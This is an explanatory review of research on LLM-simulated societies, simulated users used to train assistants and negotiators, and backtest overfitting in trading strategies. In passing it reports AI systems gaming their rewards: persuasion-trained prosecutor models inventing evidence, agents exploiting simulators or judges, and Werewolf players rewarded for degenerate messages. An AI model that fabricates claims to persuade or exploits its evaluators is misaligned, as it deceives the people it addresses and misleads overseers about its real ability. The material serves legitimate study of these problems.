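The researchers gave one resident, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the news reached 12 others, and five came. Of the seven who didn't, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but made no plan to go.

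The formal test measured only whether the residents were believable. One hundred people ranked answers to interview questions, and they placed the full system above both versions with components missing and crowdworkers who answered as the residents. Since a simulation can't be more human than people are, the ranking must partly reflect other qualities, such as fluency. The residents were also too agreeable. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that didn't suit her character, and she eventually said she loved literature.

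Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars, but later societies are much larger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), AgentSociety has over 10,000 agents and OASIS supports up to a million. AgentSociety simulates life in a city so researchers can try out policies, while OASIS imitates social media platforms. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, adds flexibility more than size. It borrows the game master from tabletop role-playing games. Agents state in ordinary language what they are trying to do, and the game master decides what happens, so a designer can set up a new situation without programming a new world.

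### Do they predict how societies behave?

A larger simulated society isn't necessarily more accurate. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the behaviour looked plausible, and some of those judgements came from language models. Even studies that used human data often checked the wrong thing. For instance, showing that simulated posts are written in a realistic style does little to validate a simulation of how a platform's algorithm affects sharing.

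Most of the studies also ran their simulation only once, partly because of cost, although the same society can develop differently each time. At the prices Larooij and Törnberg quote, a modest run with 100 agents cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with a better one. Testing every combination of ten values for each of two settings, ten times each, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with the better one.

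Some simulators have been checked against real-world data. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) notes that AgentSociety's developers compared its output with social indicators and large surveys. The OASIS researchers compared their agents with people on the herd effect, in which early likes or dislikes sway later readers, and found it stronger among the agents. But *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the field still has no agreed way to check such models, even as they spread into policy analysis and epidemiology. It calls for shared benchmarks and open data before further expansion.

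Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well a language model can imitate individual users, the building blocks of a simulated platform. They had a small Llama model try to reproduce replies that particular users of X had sent to politicians, and scored the overlap with the real wording from 0 to 1. In English, the model scored 0.019 when it saw only examples of a user's earlier replies and 0.239 after fine-tuning. In German, fine-tuning raised the score only from 0.005 to 0.021. A separate program predicted whether a user would reply, and it was right about 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. The researchers conclude that a simulator needs validation in the setting where it will be used. Their tests covered only very active users and single messages, so the results don't show whether a simulated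 argument would develop as a real one does.

### Interaction or memory?

Contamination is also a problem for simulations of whole societies, because the agents may reproduce a famous result from the model's training data. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, another position paper, argues more generally that matching an outcome doesn't identify the process that produced it. A program training in a simulated society needs the simulation to get the process right, because the program's actions will create situations that nobody has published results for.

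*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduces a test called SILICA to separate the two explanations. The test puts groups of agents through five classic experiments, then changes the payoffs so that the well-known result is no longer the profitable one. The paper applies it to twelve models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

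One of the experiments is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a share of 100 points, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. People often refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, a refusal earns the responder 40 points, so the responder does better by refusing any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models consistently refused those offers. Another, Qwen3-32B, began refusing offers of 30 or less but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the usual human threshold and not the new payoffs. A third model accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

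In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people tend to betray their partner in the last round, when no future cooperation is left to protect. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better. Qwen3-32B cooperated through the first nine rounds but still betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds. Since betrayal now lowered its own payoff, the model was probably repeating the familiar pattern from the standard game.

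Memory can also be the wrong explanation. In a third experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs and each proposed a name from a list of ten, until the group settled on one. With several models, the group agreed almost at once, always on the first name in the list, which could be mistaken for memory of the experiment's outcome. But Bin Tareaf noticed that every agent had seen the names in the same order. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the fastest groups needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50 or fewer, though they generally still settled on the same name as before. The shared order had made agreement easier, and so had the fact that the agents were copies of one model with the same preferences, so a program that practises coordination on such a group learns little about coordinating with strangers.

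The simulated societies matched people most closely at the beginning of an interaction. In the public goods game, four players repeatedly decide how much of their money to put into a common pool that benefits everyone. People start by giving about half and give less over the rounds. Eight of eleven models started close to the human level, but none finished close to it, and seven gave more at the end than at the start. A simple rule that has players respond to what others gave came closer to human behavior, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

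Small changes in presentation also affected the results. Listing the two possible actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) likewise found that reformatting a player's description without changing its meaning could change the outcome of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

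SILICA did not test the leading models, which may do better. The only model that adjusted to the altered payoffs in the ultimatum game was also the only one trained for step-by-step reasoning. But it came no closer than the others to human cooperation rates, so a model can respond sensibly to incentives without responding as people do.

### Scoring a conversation

A simulated society becomes a training ground when someone adds a reward. SOTOPIA (2023) adds one to conversations between two characters, each with a background, a secret and a private goal. In one scenario, Sophia wants to sell apples at $2.00 a pound and Mia, a shopkeeper, wants to pay $1.50. When they finish, a judge marks each character on seven criteria. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained are scored from 0 to 10, and relationship and financial benefit from −5 to 5. A character loses up to 10 points for giving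 away a secret and up to 10 for breaking a social rule.

Later projects turned these marks into training signals. SOTOPIA-π trained a model to imitate successful conversations, and SOTOPIA-RL used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each message. In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single small Qwen model played both characters in about 3,200 conversations. GPT-5 marked each character at the end, and the combined mark was the reward. The training program divided the reward first among the character's messages, then among the words of each message.

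The trained model then held 100 conversations with its untrained original. It scored moderately higher than the original on the criteria used in training, and the gains were larger on five new criteria, including persuasion, empathy and willingness to compromise. In the apple scenario it offered $1.80 a pound for a bulk order, with delivery. But a version of GPT-5 again did all the scoring, and no people took part in the conversations.

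### When the partner and the judge share a taste

In another scenario, Alex wants fried chicken and Sam is trying to eat healthily. The trained model, playing Alex, proposed fried chicken tonight and promised a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as skilful use of a commitment. But the conversation ends before tomorrow, so Alex never has to keep the promise. Sam also has no memory of earlier promises, whereas a real friend might remember that Alex had broken them.

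Errors like this are hard to detect when the same language model plays the partner and scores the result. Suppose that with real people a frank proposal would earn 6 points and a warm promise 5. If the simulated partner is more easily persuaded by warmth than real people are, the promise gains a point. If the judge also overrates warmth, the promise gains another and scores 7. Training then favours the promise, and a test with the same partner and judge shows an improvement, although the program has become worse at dealing with people. A neutral judge would remove only the second error, leaving the two options tied at 6.

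*One Model, All Roles* used a partner and a judge from different companies. This helps if the two models favour different responses, but they may not, since chatbots from different developers share many habits. Larooij and Törnberg also cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own output. SOTOPIA-π used human raters alongside an automated judge and found that the judge overrated models trained for social interaction.

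One way to avoid relying on a judge is to reward agents for winning a game. Jiang and colleagues tried this with Werewolf, a party game in which a few secret werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. The winning side got a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a reduction for players eliminated early. When the trained model played the werewolves, their win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. But one side always wins, however badly everyone plays, so training could also reward players for repeating the rules or mixing languages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-5 check every message and cancel the reward for bad ones, so the training still needed a judge.

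### Is plausible variety enough?

Not all supporters of simulated societies claim that the simulations can predict real ones. Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, consider them ready for pilot and exploratory studies, and see accurate simulations as a future source of data for training AI systems. One can also argue for training in simulations that don't predict accurately. To forecast how many people will come to a party, a simulation needs the right proportions of enthusiasts, busy people and people who say yes but stay at home, but to teach someone to organise parties it only needs to include all three, as Smallville did. Domain randomization relies on the same reasoning, and Jakobi's crude maze simulator shows that it can work for robots.

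The argument requires real variety, though, and Wu and colleagues' review showed that simulated people usually have too little. Variety also can't correct agents that react in the opposite way to people. Letting players fine one another raises contributions to a common pool in human groups, but it lowered them in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could make the comparison. A program that practised on groups of those simulated agents would learn that fines reduce contributions, and adding more agents with the same fault wouldn't correct that.

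Mixing different models adds variety, but the mix may not include groups that behave like human ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each model played against itself, ten of SILICA's twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. Average cooperation rates in human studies range from 20% to 50%. A program could practise with all twelve groups and never encounter one that cooperated about as often as people do.

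## Systems trained on simulated people and then tested on real people

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues had people use assistants trained with different simulated users, to test directly whether a simulator can teach a skill. A simulator's resemblance to people doesn't show this.

### An experiment that changed only the simulated user

Each assistant started as the same small language model, with 3 billion parameters. For every practice conversation, a language model summarised what a real WildChat user had wanted, such as a more concise version of a text. The simulated user was given this goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages. After up to five exchanges, two other language models scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average was the assistant's reward.

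All the simulated users came from one model with 14 billion parameters. The simplest was a role-player told to act as a user and avoid giving too much detail. A second role-player took over after a real user's opening message, and a third had a randomly chosen personality, such as that of an impatient person who expects quick answers. The last was a simulator fine-tuned on WildChat to write what real users write next.

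The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they picked from a list. Participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, chose the one they preferred and continued from there for at least five turns.

| Comparison | Share of choices won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
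| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

In tests with real people, training the assistant with the role-player made no detectable difference, while training it with the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest but clear advantage. Participants often described the responses of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They often described those of the assistant trained with the role-player as stiff and full of bullet points.

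Only the simplest role-player took part in the human study. To compare the others, the researchers used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Language models check each reply against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the three role-players raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. The best role-player produced nearly two thirds of the gain that the fine-tuned simulator did, so the human study doesn't show that carefully designed role-players are useless. WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because both are based on conversations from WildChat users.

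The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, where the fine-tuned simulator outperformed the simplest role-player by 12.9 percentage points. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Those tasks usually have a correct answer, so success depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

### How the assistants did with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't practised with. The table shows average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, named after its practice partner, and each row is the simulator it was tested with.

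| Tested with | Untrained | Simplest role-player | Role-player with real openings | Role-player with personalities | Fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personalities | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
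| Second fine-tuned simulator, from later chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant that practised with the simplest role-player gained 20 points with that partner but only 12 with the fine-tuned simulator, so about 40% of its improvement depended on having a familiar partner. The assistant that practised with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 24 points with every partner, including the four it had not practised with.

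Simulator exploitation would produce this pattern, and Suh and colleagues suspect that role-players reward a narrow set of habits. A milder explanation is that the role-players rarely wrote vague or reluctant messages, so the assistants never learned to deal with them. Whatever the cause, in tests with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with real openings fell further behind at each later turn, much as one would expect from the simulation lemma.

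Testing on a second simulator also has limits. The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 12 points above the untrained one on an unfamiliar fine-tuned simulator, yet people had no preference between the two. This may be partly because the human study used different tasks, and training may also have taught the assistant to please the judges. Testing across simulators correctly predicted which of the two trained assistants people would prefer, but it would have wrongly predicted that both were better than the untrained one. Zhou and colleagues likewise advise that agreement between several simulators can't replace testing with people.

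Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from human data. The third kind of role-player gave WildBench scores of 57.7% with the original model, 57.5% with a newer model of the same size and 59.2% with a 32-billion-parameter model, with no statistically significant gain. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave scores of 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. A larger role-player may write more fluently without writing more like a user. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5 and a model with 397 billion parameters did little better than one with 8 billion when asked to write what a particular Reddit or chatbot user would write next.

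Suh and colleagues' experiment covers a narrow part of social skill because the participants wanted the assistant to succeed. A hotel owner negotiating a price has reasons to mislead the other side, and records of people asking a chatbot for help contain few examples of such deception. The 3-billion-parameter assistant also lacked much of what a leading model has already learned, and the assistants trained with larger simulators were not tested with people.

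### Why resemblance and usefulness can disagree

In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, UserLM-8B and the other fine-tuned simulators resembled people less than the best prompted ones did. But Suh and colleagues built their fine-tuned simulator using UserLM's method, and training with it worked better than training with a prompted one.

The most likely explanation is that a τ-bench customer is a more complicated role than a WildChat user. Fine-tuning seems to help when the human data match the task. *ChatBench* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o simulated people using a chatbot to answer test questions, it failed to reproduce their mistakes and so overestimated how well they would do. Fine-tuning it on people's conversations about such questions brought its results closer to those of real people.

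The two studies also measure different things. The User-Sim Index deducts points for excessive politeness, which may hardly affect what an assistant learns. But a simulator that withholds information forces the assistant to ask for it, even if the simulator's style is unconvincing. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text-based simulators, lists accuracy and usefulness to the agent as separate standards for evaluating a simulator. To find out how closely accuracy and usefulness are related, researchers would have to train assistants on simulators ranging from lifelike to crude, then test all the assistants with people on the same task.

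A simulator can apparently do well on both standards. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained at Meta in three stages. It learned first from human conversations, then from users' accounts of why they wrote each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for showing 13 realistic habits, such as changing a requirement midway or refusing to answer a clarifying question, at suitable moments. On four benchmarks, including the User-Sim Index, it resembled people more closely than leading general-purpose models did.

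Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They tested both with nine unfamiliar simulated users, and the first agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. This extends Suh and colleagues' finding to a much stronger role-player, but only in simulation.

*StudentSim* (2026) rewarded an AI tutor when a simulated student's answer improved after the tutor's help. Expert raters found the tutor more accurate and more personal when it trained with a simulated student that had learned from real students' records than when it trained with one that was role-playing. The ratings don't show whether real students would learn more.

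### Role-players can sometimes teach

*CollabLLM* (2025) had more success with a role-playing simulator. It trained an assistant to work actively with the user, for instance by asking questions, and rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of a simulated conversation. In a test with 201 people, 63.8% found this assistant highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the Llama model it was based on. People also finished their tasks 10.4% faster.

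This seems to conflict with the 50.6% in Suh and colleagues' study, which followed the same test protocol. But *CollabLLM* used a larger assistant and a different reward, and it didn't compare simulators. A role-player may be good enough to teach an assistant to ask what the user wants, because real users also benefit from that question. It may be much less suited to teaching skills that depend on how a person reacts, such as knowing when to stop asking.

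*UserRL* (2025) trained assistants in eight environments where language models played the users. It reports that the assistants did well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real users.

### What earlier experiments with games showed

Researchers met the same problem in games before language models made conversation easy to simulate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) studied agents in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a small kitchen and must deliver as many soups as possible. Agents trained with copies of themselves worked smoothly with those copies but did much worse with people, because each had adapted to a partner that moved exactly as it would. An agent trained with a model of human players did better with people.

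In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to work with people without using records of human play. They first trained a group of agents separately from different random starting points, and kept early, less skilled versions as well as finished ones. The new agent then practised with all of them. It worked better with people than did agents that had practised only with copies of themselves or with an imitation of human players.

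This is domain randomization applied to partners. It probably works in *Overcooked* because both cooks want the same thing and can take only a few actions. Independently trained agents are likely to try most of the routes a person might take, and their early versions stand in for people who hesitate or get in the way. But training several agents from scratch is unlikely to produce the range of excuses a supplier might give for a late delivery.

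The board game *Diplomacy* is closer to institutional work, because its seven players form alliances and can break them. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned a version of the game without messages and without human data. DORA became very strong in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, it did well among copies of itself but poorly among agents that had learned from human games.

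The difference comes from the kind of game. When two players have directly opposed interests, a system can learn a strategy that holds up against any opponent by playing against itself. With seven players, success depends on which alliances the others expect and which moves they treat as hostile. A system that practices with copies of itself can develop customs that no human group shares. Bargaining has this problem even with two people, because both can lose if they fail to agree.

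Meta's Cicero (2022) played *Diplomacy* and also conversed with the other players. It learned from records of human games and messages, and its planning favoured moves that people might plausibly make. Liu and colleagues, who built a different program to haggle over Amazon products, call Cicero the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game.

Training the practice partner on human data isn't enough on its own, however. The partner in *Deal or No Deal?* was also trained on human data, but reinforcement learning against it made the bot worse at negotiating with people. The reward didn't discourage the bot from steering the conversation into situations that weren't in its partner's training data. Cicero's preference for humanlike moves helped keep it in familiar situations.

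### A negotiator trained without a simulated partner

Alibaba's travel company Fliggy has tested a trained AI negotiator on hotel managers, whose interests conflict with the company's. The agent asks them to lower room prices, often for several bookings in one call. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it on 6,632 examples prepared by people, including language experts and staff who negotiate these prices. Such examples typically show two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and mark the better one.

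A reward model learned from these choices to score new replies. A second language model judged matters such as tact and whether the agent had followed the company's procedure, and fixed rules checked prices and forbidden phrases. The total reward was

R_total = R_model × (1 ± E/100)

where E combines the judge's and the rules' scores and stays between −100 and 100. The sign is chosen so that a good E always helps. For example, a reply with a score of 2 from the reward model gets 3 if E is 50 and 1 if E is −50. The extra checks can therefore double or cancel the reward model's score but can't reverse it, so the agent couldn't earn a high reward just by obeying the rules.

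The company then compared the agent with its existing system in 9,653 real conversations. The share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.32% to 25.26%, a rate Zeng and colleagues describe as comparable to that of human staff. The share of hotels that responded to the opening words rose from 46.72% to 58.86%.

The older system chose its replies by classifying what the hotel manager wanted, so the live comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of using a modern language model. But three experts who read 30 conversations rated the model 3.43 out of 5 before training and 4.63 after, which suggests the training contributed.

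This result is good evidence that a program can learn to negotiate with real people without many live trials, but it doesn't support simulation, because the skill came from people who already knew how to negotiate. The company also used failures in live conversations to find gaps in its rules and instructions. Practice with a simulated hotel manager might have helped the agent discover better tactics than its teachers knew, or it might have taught the agent tactics that worked in simulation but would have made real managers hang up.

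### Skills tested only on simulated partners

Most recent training studies in bargaining and persuasion have no comparable live test. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a sales agent from Meituan, another Chinese company. Its simulated customer had learned from 10,000 samples of real conversations, the kind of human grounding that Suh and colleagues recommend. The agent's conversion rate rose from 22.23% after imitation training to 24.44% after reinforcement learning, but the customers in that test were simulated and a language model judged the results. GPT-4.1 rated the simulator slightly above human experts, but this is weak evidence of realism because language models are poor at detecting simulated users.

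*SocialRL*, a training method from Microsoft, covers more kinds of negotiation. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on six tasks, including haggling, job interviews and arranging meetings. The model averaged 0.627, close to the scores of much larger GPT models (0.613 to 0.625). As a buyer, it opened below its target price 78% of the time, up from 3% before training.

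Hua and colleagues also measured whether practice on one task helped with another. It did when the tasks had a similar structure, and practice on a negotiation with many issues helped with nearly all the others. Practice on tasks with an unusual structure did not help with other tasks. Even in simulation, social skill doesn't seem to be a single ability that any practice improves, so a program that has learned to haggle well may have learned little about getting a budget approved.

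A program's learned skills can also fail when competitors are added. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) put several kinds of software negotiators in one market. A program that had trained only in separate two-party negotiations made far fewer deals once rivals competed for the same scarce customers. Training with rivals prevented this, but the new version failed because the data it received in use differed from its training data.

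*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces PersuArena, the most elaborate simulation for practicing persuasion so far, which is based on psychological theories. Each simulated person has a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pressured. If the persuader uses the same tactic more than twice without progress, the person becomes permanently resistant to it. This rule blocks the repetition that earlier bots learned, but the designers chose the threshold rather than measuring it in people.

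After every turn, the program privately asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, including whether they feel more open to the proposal than before. For each answer it subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", then averages the three results to get a belief score B. The reward for a turn is half the change in B:

r_t = (B_t − B_{t−1}) / 2

A message that raises B from 0.1 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.1, even if the person hasn't agreed to anything yet. This makes it easier to tell which message helped. With these rewards added to the reward for the final decision, the persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 scenarios. The best version without them reached 35.8%, and the best model without special training reached 25.8%. The persuader also did well with simulated people based on other language models. But the rewards came from one model's reports about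 itself, and no one can read a real person's probability of "yes" after each sentence.

A simulated person can also be harder to persuade than a real one. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared people with a bot that made rational decisions based on the information it received. Both human persuaders and OpenAI's o3 succeeded far more often with people than they would have with the bot. A program that practised on the bot could learn to abandon arguments that work on people.

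Rewarding persuasion can also teach dishonesty. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a simulated juror, who reported a probability of convicting after each turn. The reward was the change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

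One model moved a juror who started at 10% up by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In the case of a man killed during a ghost scare in 1804, for example, a prosecutor claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence didn't establish. The models also invented more claims in two settings where they hadn't trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

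The reward didn't distinguish lying from honest methods such as logical argument, which were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief. The models became worse during training at recognising their own false claims, so not all of the inventions were deliberate. A real juror might catch some of these claims or believe them, so this behaviour isn't necessarily simulator exploitation. If real people do believe them, the models have learned a harmful skill that transfers outside the simulation.

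Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by combining instructions about acceptable methods, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics. Teaching the models to detect false claims didn't reliably make them more honest. The penalties were practical because every case came with a complete list of evidence, so another language model could check each claim against it. A salesperson or a manager arguing for a budget can bring up anything, so a simulation of those conversations would need a much more capable fact-checker.

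## Trading strategies that worked on past data and then met live markets

Few negotiators and persuaders trained in simulation have been carefully tested with real people, but investment firms have spent decades designing strategies on past data and then risking money on them. Suppose a firm is considering the rule "own a share whenever its average price over the past 10 days is above its average over the past 50". It first runs a *backtest*, a crude simulation in which a program replays past prices day by day, buys and sells according to the rule, and adds up the profit. The recorded prices never respond to those trades, just as a negotiating partner reading from a script would not respond to an offer.

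Traders often score a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which compares the average return with how much the returns vary:

SR = (m / s) × √q

Here m is the average return per period above what a safe investment such as a government note pays, s is the standard deviation of those returns, and q is the number of periods in a year. A strategy that beats government notes by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

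### The best of many worthless strategies

A worthless strategy has a true average return of zero, but luck moves its measured average up or down. With q returns a year for y years, the measured average has a standard error of s/√(yq), where s is the standard deviation of the returns. The annual Sharpe ratio is the average divided by s and multiplied by √q, so its standard error is 1/√y. With five years of data that is about 0.45, and a worthless strategy has only a 1.3% chance of a measured ratio above 1.

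A ratio above 1 would be good evidence if the researcher had tested only one strategy, but researchers usually test many and keep the best. If 45 worthless strategies are independent of one another, the chance that all of them stay below 1 is 0.987 to the power of 45, or about 56%. The other 44% of the time, at least one looks like a success. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the average Sharpe ratio of the best of N worthless strategies:

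E[best] ≈ [ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)) ] / √y

Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The constants e and γ are about 2.718 and 0.577. For 45 strategies, the two Z⁻¹ values are 2.01 and 2.40. Their weighted sum is 2.24, and dividing by √5 gives 1.0.

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best ratio, one year of data | Expected best ratio, five years of data |
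|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 45 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Bailey and colleagues therefore advise against trying more than 45 independent strategies on five years of data. They write that anyone who does is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1. That is too strong, since the chance with 45 strategies is 44%. But the best of the 45 has an 81% chance of exceeding 0.8, which many investors would also find attractive.

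They also show how easily this happens with an ordinary trading idea. They generated about four years of random daily prices, then searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the day of entry, the number of days held, the loss that triggers a sale, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By a standard statistical test, the probability that its true ratio was below zero was under 1%, even though the prices contained no pattern.

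Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way and can try far more than 8,800 variants. The best variant's score can overstate how good it is even when the price record has no errors, whereas simulator exploitation requires a fault in the simulator.

### Estimating the risk of a lucky choice

The usual protection is to hold back part of the data and test the chosen strategy on it. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object that an experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the held-back years, and that one unlucky choice of years can sink a good strategy or save a bad one. They propose using every part of the record for both purposes:

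1. Record the profit or loss of all N strategies in every period.
2. Cut the record into 16 blocks of equal length and choose eight of them.
3. Find the strategy with the best Sharpe ratio in those eight blocks, and note how it ranks among all N in the other eight.
4. Repeat this for each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks out of 16.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* is the share of these splits in which the strategy chosen on one half ranks below the median in the other. If past success does not predict later success, the share is about 50%. It can be higher because both halves come from one record, so a strategy with an ordinary total that did unusually well in one half must have done badly in the other. The probability is 74% in one of the paper's examples, but only 4% for the chosen version of a real investment strategy. The paper's proposed rule is to reject strategies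 with a probability above 5%.

A low probability means that the ranking is stable, but the top-ranked strategy may still lose money if all N do. The calculation also requires a complete list of everything the researcher tried, and Bailey and colleagues complain that researchers almost never report how many trials preceded a published backtest. The same problem may affect a bot that succeeds in simulated negotiations, since its developers may have trained dozens of versions and reported only one.

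### How strategies did afterwards

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 strategies written by users of Quantopian, a website for designing trading programs. Each strategy was tested on at least six months of data from after it was designed. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, as the selection argument predicts. A machine learning model that combined many features of the backtest, including its volatility and largest loss, explained 17% of the variation.

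The 2.5% figure makes backtests look slightly worse than they are, because six months is a short test. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4. If the strategies' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even backtests that measured them perfectly would explain only about 11% of the variation in the six-month results.

Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of about 215 strategies that investment banks had designed and sold. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live use, and the drop was larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

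These comparisons don't show why performance fell. A strategy may have been lucky in the backtest, or it may have found a real pattern that later disappeared. McLean and Pontiff (2016) estimated the two causes separately in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* They collected 97 company characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. For each, they simulated buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst. They then compared the returns in three periods: the years covered by the original study's data, the years between the end of that data and the study's publication, and the years after publication.

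| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years in the original study | 0.582% |
| After the study's data, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

A predictor that was only a fluke should stop earning returns as soon as the study's data end, whether or not anyone has read the study. If other investors are copying it, its return should fall further once the study is public. After adjusting for differences between predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower between the end of the data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Some traders may have learned of a predictor before publication, so statistical bias explains at most the 26% fall. The remaining 32 points are a minimum estimate of the effect of other people's trading after publication.

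Other evidence in the study supports this reading. After publication, trading in the affected shares increased, and so did bets against shares with low predicted returns. Returns after publication were lowest for shares that were cheap and safe to trade, where copying is easiest. But it remains uncertain how much of the decline came from copying and how much from overfitting. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that a predictor's year of publication explains 30% of the variation in how far Sharpe ratios fell. Newer predictors lost more, which is consistent with both more copying and more searching through the data. The other important factors in that study point to overfitting.

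The average return after publication, 0.264% a month before trading costs, is still above zero. So people can learn something from past records that remains partly true after others know about it.

### How a strategy's own trades can remove its profit

Suppose large funds sell a certain stock at the end of every month, pushing its price from $100 to $99, and the price recovers the next morning. A program trained on past prices learns to buy at $99 and sell at $100. But every 10,000 shares it buys raise the price it pays by 10 cents, and every 10,000 it sells lower the price it receives by the same amount.

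| Shares traded | Price paid | Price received | Profit in the backtest | Real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $99.10 | $99.90 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 25,000 | $99.25 | $99.75 | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| 50,000 | $99.50 | $99.50 | $50,000 | $0 |

The backtest correctly measured a real pattern, but the profit disappears in live trading because the program's own buying pushes the price back up. Five firms that each trade 10,000 shares have the same effect as one that trades 50,000, so a strategy can also stop working when competitors discover it.

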